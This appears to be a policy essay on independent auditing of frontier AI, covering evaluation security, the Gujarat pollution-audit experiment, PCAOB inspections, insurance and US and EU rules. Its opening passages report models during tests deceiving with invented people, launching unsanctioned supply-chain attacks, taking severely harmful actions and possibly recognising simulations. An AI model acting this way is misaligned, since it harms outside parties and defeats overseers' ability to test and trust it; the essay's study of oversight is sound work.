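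Anthropic published its assessment on 23 October, the same day as AISI, and called the use of invented people "a severe form of dishonesty". *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, had attributed this incident and Anthropic's own earlier ones to a failure of operational security, along with motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. AISI had reason to stress the model's behaviour and Anthropic the test's set-up, so it is to their credit that each admitted faults on its own side. However, they had shared their findings while they worked, and AISI has given METR the transcripts for a separate review.

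Mythos 5.1 seems to be better than Mythos 5, though not by enough. It took severely harmful actions in about 30% of Anthropic's simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Part of the drop could be because the newer model recognised the simulation more often, as may have happened with Opus 5.5.

The incident also reduced outside testing. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic suspended some outside cyber tests as well. It released Mythos 5.1 during this period, so AISI might have been unable to run all its usual tests even if it had received the model in time. By October, AISI had access to Mythos 5.1 and its full reasoning for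 the replay.

### Protections to require before testing

A government should set the same security conditions for its own testers and for private ones. The two sets of incidents suggest these:

- **On-site rooms.** Auditors read the most sensitive records and use unreleased models on the developer's premises, or in a secure government building. Travel and booking slow the work down. On its own premises, the developer can also see who is reading what, and it can end the visit.
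- **Security clearances.** Only people with clearance see findings that could help an attacker. Vetting can take months and excludes many foreign researchers. The government also decides who passes, so it could keep out an evaluator that had embarrassed it.
- **Isolation from the internet.** Agents work in a closed system unless the testers can justify a particular connection. Building a realistic closed system takes time, and a model may recognise an unrealistic one. If the developer builds it, the auditor has to check that it doesn't make the test too easy or too hard.
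- **Live monitoring.** Software watches each run and can stop it, with a person on call. False alarms will interrupt some long tests. The auditor should control the monitor, because a developer that can stop a test can also stop an awkward one.
- **Spending alerts and limits.** Every access key has a limit, and unusual use triggers a warning. This costs very little, though a low limit can cut off a long test before the model has shown what it can do. A developer that receives the alerts may also learn which tests the auditor is running.
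- **A duty to report incidents.** The auditor promptly tells the developer, the supervising public body and anyone affected. Reporting takes staff away from the emergency. It can also put future access at risk, so the developer should not be the only one to receive the report or be able to edit it.

How far to isolate a model is the hardest choice, because isolation can make a test both safer and less informative. One compromise is to replace the live internet with a stored copy of the web, as OpenAI now does when training its most advanced models, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. A stored copy lets a model look things up without giving it anyone to attack. This would suit many audits, but not tests of how a model handles changing websites or people who reply.

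A full simulation is safer still. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes testing the model for unauthorised attacks before its public release, with other AI models imitating everything it could reach. Astra created fake identities, but nothing it did could reach a real person. Simulation is a good way to look for bad behaviour but a poor way to show that a model is free of it, particularly a model as good at recognising simulations as Astra. Before trusting a clean result, testers may need to give the model a small, closely watched connection to the real internet. AISI now requires its staff to justify any such connection.

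Clearances and certificates would not have prevented the worst of these incidents. METR has an outside security certification, and AISI has cleared staff and secure premises. In both cases, somebody made a reasonable decision about a low-risk activity, and nobody checked whether the risk was still low. The supervising body should therefore ask to see the plan for each dangerous test, including what the model could reach if it ignored its instructions. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

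These problems are a weak argument for leaving the tests to developers, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests also led to break-ins at other organisations. Developers hold the model weights, so a security failure at one of them could do more damage than one at METR.

Auditors could most easily improve how they report incidents. AISI told GitHub, the website that hosts the software project, worked with it to notify the users the model had contacted, and published its first account a week after the alert. METR told the developer about the stolen key once it had traced the problem, but the public did not hear of the March theft until August. METR also showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes. A fixed deadline, with a short public notice first and the technical details later, would leave less room for such delays.

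## Choosing, paying and supervising private auditors

A deadline for reporting incidents achieves little unless somebody can penalise an auditor that misses it. That should not be the developer, which may prefer an auditor that keeps quiet. A government that relies on private auditors therefore has to decide who hires them, who pays them and who checks their work. An experiment in India measured how much these choices can matter.

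### How a paying client makes an auditor lenient

Suppose an evaluator gets a third of its income from one developer and finds that the developer's new model is close to a danger threshold. Another month of testing might show whether the model crosses it, but would delay the launch, and the evaluator's contract is up for renewal in the spring. Even if nobody at the developer makes a threat, the evaluator knows that it could lose the contract over a difficult report, and it can tell itself that the result was within the margin of error.

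An auditor that also advises the developer on safeguards can lose both contracts over a critical report, and it may end up judging safeguards that it helped design. A developer can also get a lenient audit without pressuring anyone, by asking three firms how they would run a test and hiring the one with the least demanding plan. The two stricter firms lose the work and may be less strict next time.

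Brundage and colleagues point out that a fee that doesn't depend on the result still leaves a conflict of interest, because the auditor may think that future work or access depends on a favourable report. Even METR, which takes no fees, has to worry about access.

Honest auditors can still be biased toward their clients. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. It also describes a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

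### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. The rules included many of the safeguards people now propose for AI. The board certified the auditors and reviewed their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the reports.

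Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The pollution board worked with Duflo and colleagues on a reform. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, it approved the changes under study and took part in the study team. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

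- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not compete for audits of these plants.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

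Duflo and colleagues also had the colleges check some plants audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for airborne particles, including 73% in a narrow band just below it, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

The new rules cut these false reports by 80%, to about 5% of readings. But auditors still reported 39% of airborne particle readings as just under the limit, while the colleges found only 14% in that range. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting better firms.

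Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was nearly all in water pollution. Its exact size is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

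The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, apparently because of how the board punished offenders. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where owners expected severe punishment.

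Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus may have helped by itself, because reported pollution jumped when it began. They tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The central fund was also paid for with money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether factory owners would fight a levy or try to influence the fund.

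### What would work with few developers and few auditors

Random assignment would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, whereas perhaps one or two independent organisations can lead a full audit of a frontier developer, and conflicts of interest may rule those out. An AI auditor also needs weeks to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. A public body could instead appoint a lead auditor for about three years and forbid the developer to dismiss it. The developer would then have nothing to gain by shopping around.

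The central fund is the easiest part to copy, because billing six companies is simpler than billing several hundred. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level $1 million or more. Twenty audits a year at $1 million each would cost $20 million, or about 0.1% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The fund should pay the full cost of the work, because an underpaid auditor has a reason to skip tests.

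Repeat checks are easier with AI in one respect, because a supervisor can rerun the same test on a stored model a month later if the developer keeps that version available. A factory's emissions, by contrast, change from day to day. But there are few AI audits, and repeating a fifth of 20 means repeating only four, which is too few to compare auditors. A supervisor could instead repeat part of every audit, such as 16 of the 78 tasks in a large set of cyber tests. Staff interviews are harder to repeat, because people remember what they said the first time.

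The accuracy bonus is the most difficult part, because a judgement about whether a company manages its risks well may not have a right answer, as a pollution reading does. If auditors earned more for agreeing with a second auditor, they might learn to guess what the other would say. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Marks and colleagues did much the same when they trained a hidden aim into a model and asked four teams to find it. A supervisor could plant flaws in test models and pay a bonus to auditors who find them without raising false alarms.

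Gujarat's success depended partly on a regulator that could punish plants, and most countries have no regulator with similar power over AI developers. In the year before the experiment, the pollution board had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. If nobody can stop an AI developer from releasing a model, an honest audit may inform the public without making the company change anything.

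### Enron and the inspection of auditors

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen employees destroyed Enron documents, clients left the firm, and in 2002 it stopped auditing listed companies. Before then, large accounting firms had reviewed one another's work, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review at about the time Enron failed.

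Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted what else auditors could sell to the companies they audited. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Listed companies still hire and pay their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen wanted the law to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

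The main addition was inspection, in which PCAOB staff review finished audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They inspect the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years, and publish a report on each firm. The table shows the share of inspected audits with serious gaps in the evidence, using figures from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

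| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The combined rate for the four largest firms was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Brokerage auditors did much worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of the audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

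These figures show how often professional auditors with long-established standards sign off without enough evidence. Customers, investors and regulators could not have learned this from the audit reports themselves. The PCAOB (2026) warns in its report on KPMG that a deficiency does not necessarily mean a material error in the accounts. Its inspectors also choose most of the audits they inspect because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better.

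The sudden improvement in 2025 may not be entirely real. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, writes that earlier trends would have produced a rate of 14% to 17% for the big four. Kramer puts the odds of a drop to 8% by chance at 1 in 14,000. EY attributes its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but Kramer suspects that the inspectors became more lenient or that the board removed some of their findings.

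Several facts support the suspicion. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. A year earlier, the PCAOB had published a study of the improvement, but this time it offered no explanation. Its new chair and the chair's chief of staff both used to work for EY, whose rate fell the most among the big four. Enforcement also weakened in 2025, when the PCAOB's financial penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

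Kramer admits that this is speculation, and outsiders can't check it because the law keeps the draft reports secret. An inspector of AI auditors could avoid the same doubt by publishing how many findings its board removed after an auditor objected. It should also choose some of its inspections at random every year, so that a change in the rate can't be due only to a different choice of cases.

### Who pays, and who can press whom

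Brundage and colleagues report that donors and developers provide most of the money for AI assessments today. They list several alternatives but recommend none of them, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They want the field to have made progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Each source of money creates its own opportunities for pressure:

| Who pays | Who can press whom | What would help |
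|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer can drop a strict auditor or withhold other work | A public body approves every appointment and dismissal |
| Industry levy | Developers can lobby the fund's managers, who can drop an auditor | A compulsory levy, and a board from outside the industry |
| Public budget | Developers can lobby ministers, who can cut the auditor's money | Funding set for several years |
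| Philanthropy | Donors can steer what the auditor studies, and developers can still refuse access | Several donors, full disclosure and a legal right of access |
| Insurer | The insurer can press its auditor, and the developer can move to a less demanding insurer | Compulsory insurance with a public minimum standard for audits |

A levy comes closest to Gujarat's central fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a version in which an independent non-profit would run the fund and both choose and pay the assessors. If each developer paid into the fund but still picked its own auditor, the auditor would still have a reason to please that developer.

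Philanthropic funding lets evaluators avoid taking developers' money, but it creates other ties. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that some donors support both prominent evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for more evaluation. Opponents can then say that the campaigners are trying to create work for organisations that share their funders. Leicht would separate evaluation from advocacy by having evaluators become ordinary businesses that governments or civil society groups hire.

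The funding of the research institute AVERI shows how financial interests in auditing can overlap. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI has received money from the AI Underwriting Company and from current and former employees of frontier developers. Two AI Underwriting Company employees also helped write the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which describes insurers as "natural principals" for auditors. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the paper's reasoning, that insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, should still be judged on its merits.

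A levy seems the best way to pay for compulsory audits, as long as a public body appoints the auditors. The levy gives auditors a steady income that does not depend on the annual budget or a donor's priorities. Public funds are better for tests that involve state secrets, and philanthropy is most useful for work that neither a government nor a developer would think to commission.

### Licensed verification organisations

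The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government would decide what safety outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, each of which could devise its own tests and technical standards. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

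Dean Ball calls a similar scheme "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, has turned that version into model legislation and calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that certification under Fathom's proposal would create a rebuttable presumption that the developer had met a heightened standard of care. In a lawsuit, the court would assume the company had been careful unless the other side showed otherwise. Some state and federal legislators have taken up versions of the idea.

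Supporters argue that officials know less about frontier models than developers do, and that detailed rules soon go out of date. A private verifier could change its tests as soon as a new kind of attack appeared. Competition would also reward a verifier that found a cheaper way to run a good test.

A market for private audits could reward auditors for doing bad audits. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Gujarat's old environmental audit system supports the objection, since certified private auditors competed for clients and a large share of their reports were false.

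The power to revoke a lax verifier's licence may do little unless someone checks the verifier's work. Gujarat's board had that power too, but the threat meant little while nobody was checking the readings. Verification organisations could still work without developers choosing and paying them. The government could assign a verifier to each developer and pay it from a levy, while leaving it free to choose its methods. Verifiers would then compete to impress the government, which would need enough expertise to recognise good work.

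A government would also struggle to judge verifiers by their results when the risk is a catastrophe that has never happened. It can compare verifiers by how often the chatbots they certify give dangerous advice to children, but a lax verifier and an excellent one would have identical records on catastrophes until one occurred. For the worst risks, the government would therefore have to inspect the verifiers' tests as well as the outcomes.

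### The insurance alternative

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have a financial reason to hire a strict auditor and demand better safeguards.

Another article from the Institute for Law and AI uses fire insurance to explain why this might work. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but has no financial reason to consider their safety, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street does. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* gives the example of the mutual fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged brick buildings and better firefighting equipment. Similarly, an insurer covering several AI developers might pay for research into a safeguard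 that all of them could use.

Insurers have so far been reluctant to cover AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers are holding back because they can't see which models their customers use or whether the controls those customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way of verifying customers' defences.

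Insurers of frontier developers would have a similar problem because, according to an article in Fortune (2026), there is no independent way to tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. Compulsory insurance would therefore still require auditors, although it would change who hired them.

Insurance is weakest for the largest disasters. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, says no plausible policy could cover the damages if an AI system killed a million people. An insurer with $10 billion to lose would go bankrupt after either a $20 billion or a $2 trillion disaster, so it has no financial reason to guard more carefully against the larger one.

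The government might solve part of the problem by taking over the largest risks. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which developers of models above a certain size would pay the government a fee based on the risk they created, which would give them a reason to reduce it. Trout concedes that even governments couldn't pay for an existential disaster. The government would also have to work out how dangerous each developer was before setting the fee, as the private insurer was supposed to do.

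Insurance suits common, moderate losses, such as an agent deleting a customer's records. Brundage and colleagues think it is more promising for the everyday use of AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. A government would still need to appoint auditors and set the standard for those development risks.

### Accreditation and the firms that want it

Accreditation is a formal finding that an auditor is competent and impartial enough for a particular kind of work. Clients need such a finding. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that they can't tell which firms are able to evaluate an AI system. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. Specialists without accreditation could still do limited technical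 work under a lead auditor. Extra training could bring in academics, who often have the technical skills but not the auditing experience.

Many of the people arguing for accreditation would profit from it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews, because the White House accord doesn't say who counts as a qualified auditor. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Fathom's article quotes people from three organisations that sell assurance or related services. A compulsory licence would bring such firms customers and might keep out small non-profits or university teams that found the paperwork too expensive.

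Minimum standards are still worth having, but the assurance industry shouldn't write them alone. A public body could let new organisations qualify by finding planted flaws in a test model, even without decades of experience with corporate audits. But technical qualifications don't guarantee honest reporting. Gujarat required its audit teams to have degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and many still reported false pollution readings.

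### Conflicts of interest and legal liability

Accounting and other professions have rules to stop auditors from depending too heavily on one client. A common benchmark treats a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Frontier AI may have too few companies for a specialist auditor to stay under that limit. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House accord, each paying the same fees, would get 16.7% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest raising the limit or having auditors do more work outside frontier AI. The limit would matter much less if a central fund paid the auditor.

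They would also ban lead auditors from owning shares in a developer they audit, and require the rest of the team to disclose any holdings. Lead auditors might have to sign their findings personally, a rule that has improved results in financial auditing.

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a developer and its auditor. It stops an engineer from auditing recent colleagues and gives an auditor less reason to go easy on a possible future employer. The field is small, so a long wait would exclude many of the people who best understand the models. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees contribute to an audit as specialists with a narrow task, but not lead it. The supervisor's own leaders need similar rules, as the concerns about former EY staff at the PCAOB show.

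Legal liability can make auditors more careful, because an auditor that nobody can sue loses little by signing a careless report. But an auditor liable for every harm from a model could go bankrupt over one mistake, even if it had tried hard to avoid it. It might also fear that the developer would sue if a critical report drove down the share price. Auditors facing these risks might refuse to examine the most dangerous models.

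Brundage and colleagues recommend a limited "safe harbor", a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. It should not leave victims with nobody to sue, and it should not cover an auditor that invents results or hides a conflict of interest. Brown adds that auditors need specialist insurance, which could pay for honest mistakes that would otherwise ruin a small firm.

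### How much expertise government must keep

A supervisor has to notice when an auditor has used a weak test, repeat the test properly and decide who is right if the results differ. The earlier central estimate for a full government team was 218 testers. Repeating a fifth of their work would take about 44 testers, or 66 staff including managers and support. That is far fewer people than a full testing agency would need, but still more than CAISI's regular budget could pay for.

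A government could hire outside specialists for some repeat tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did, provided the specialists don't compete for the same audits. The final judgement is harder to outsource. If two capable teams disagree about whether a model can help somebody make a weapon, an official who has never run such a test will have little basis for choosing between them. Government staff should therefore run some complete evaluations themselves to keep up their skills.

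Brundage and colleagues want the supervisor to be a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, partly so that it can pay more than the civil service. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and would inspect auditors, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. To reduce capture, its board would include many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members. The last provision addresses a weakness in the American model, where the SEC was able to replace almost the entire PCAOB board. It would be the hardest to arrange, because the United States would have to give other countries a say in who supervises the auditors of its most valuable companies.

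## How current laws and agreements assign the work

A developer that releases a frontier model in December 2026 deals with a voluntary agreement with the White House, a reporting law in California and another about to take effect in New York. If it sells the model in Europe, it also falls under an EU law that lets officials demand access to the model. No government has yet set up a body with board members from several countries to supervise AI auditors. The existing arrangements differ on who audits the developer, who chooses the auditor, who pays, what access the auditor is guaranteed, who sees the result, and what happens if the developer fails.

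### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which later White House statements name instead. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any foreign developer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

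webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of "controls and audits" that each company promised:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into other systems.
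2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

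The fourth layer gives internal auditors the direct access to the board that they need, but it doesn't stop the same people from designing a safeguard and then auditing it.

The third layer is narrower than it looks, because the company decides how its controls are intended to operate. Suppose a developer builds a filter to block questions about nerve agents, but only in English. If the filter catches every English question, the auditor can truthfully report that it operates as intended, even though anyone could get past it by asking in French. A stricter text would have required the auditor to judge whether the controls were good enough.

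The wording also lets a company choose between an "auditor" and an "evaluator", who may have different skills. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance firms know how to examine governance and internal controls, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A customer might also read a favourable report on a few controls as an endorsement of the whole system.

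The published terms do not specify how much of the model or the company's records the auditor may see, how long the audit should last, or whether the company may dismiss an auditor it dislikes. They also do not guarantee a public report, although the stated aim is to give customers and the public confidence.

A company that breaks the accord faces no new legal penalty. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that this leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but sees questions still open.

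Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is about whether self-regulation can work here. The accord gives journalists, investors and legislators a promise they can hold the companies to. The signatories also accepted that turning the steps into law over time might make sense, which will make it harder for them to argue later that outside audits are unworkable.

### The deadlines of December 2026

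The accord originally had no dates. The administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed some with the companies on 3 December. Stan lists them:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
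| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The last item is weaker than the others because a company only has to "aim" to hold the meeting, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also reports.

Each company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will presumably check. An auditor that starts early could point out gaps in a draft, but it might then be judging standards that it helped to write. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so there could be six different minimums. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, but until they settle on them, clean reports from different companies' auditors won't be comparable.

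By early December none of the six appeared to have publicly named an auditor for the accord. Anthropic has the least left to do, because METR already has staff in its offices and the accord accepts an evaluator in place of an auditor. But METR has mostly studied how dangerous the models are, which is different from checking whether each of the company's controls works. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will provide meaningful oversight.

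A company could also buy a more standardized package. Desai describes one offered jointly by the accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly testing suits products that change often. But the package is designed for businesses that buy AI agents, so it might not cover the risk of bioweapons or models that only the developer's own staff use.

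When the companies announce their auditors, the contract terms will matter more than which firms they hired. A well-known firm with two weeks, a list of approved documents and no right to publish could find out less than a little-known firm with access to the logs.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, roughly meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

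SB 53 does not require an outside audit or give outside evaluators a right of access. A company's framework must cover its use of third parties to assess risks, and the report that accompanies a new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply with the second rule by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally.

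The law does require a company to follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. So if a developer wrote the accord's external audit into its California framework, the state could enforce what had been a voluntary promise to the White House. The company could later remove the audit, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million penalty would be a small deterrent in itself, at about 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year.

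In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether people used the model in high-risk settings.

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which are private certifiers. Critics fear these certifiers would compete to please developers. AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Both laws define this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes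 or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

These laws settle who may do certain audits, but another law has to require them. SB 53 does not, so for now the register would not lead to an audit of any frontier developer. An auditor hired only to check the accord might not even need to register, because the accord isn't state law. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that companies must now have audits, but de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* more accurately says that no model is yet audited under these laws.

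The register's opening date is also a problem. If developers keep releasing major models about every 110 days, each will release seven more between the signing of AB 1405 and the opening of the register. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a Californian auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills and called on Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. There is no national standard yet for California's rules to conflict with, and the long delay gives the state time to adopt one if it appears, though the alliance has a point about duplication.

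New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it lets the developer decide whether an outsider tests the model. The new office may be the most important difference between the two laws, because it will have staff whose job is to read what developers submit.

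A few other states have also adopted some form of verification organisation, according to Leicht.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes furthest, because it gives a public body a legal right to examine a model. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The rules cover any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

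The developer must first evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can then check this work by demanding documents under Article 91. If those are not enough to judge whether the company has complied, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by issuing an alert.

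The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording looks broad enough to cover white-box access, though a developer might well contest a demand for its weights.

The Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the European market.

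Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories must test a model with systemic risk themselves and also have independent external evaluators test it before release. They can skip the external testing if they show that the model is as safe as another that has already been through the full assessment. They can also skip it if they looked early enough for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none.

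The second exception is realistic, given how few qualified evaluators there are, but developers could come to rely on it routinely. A developer that offered poor terms might get no applicants and then release the model without an outside test. The AI Office would have to check what terms the developer had offered as well as whether it had advertised.

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, any written reasoning it produces, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The accord is much less specific. The developer chooses the evaluators, but it must send their available reports to the AI Office or explain why there were none.

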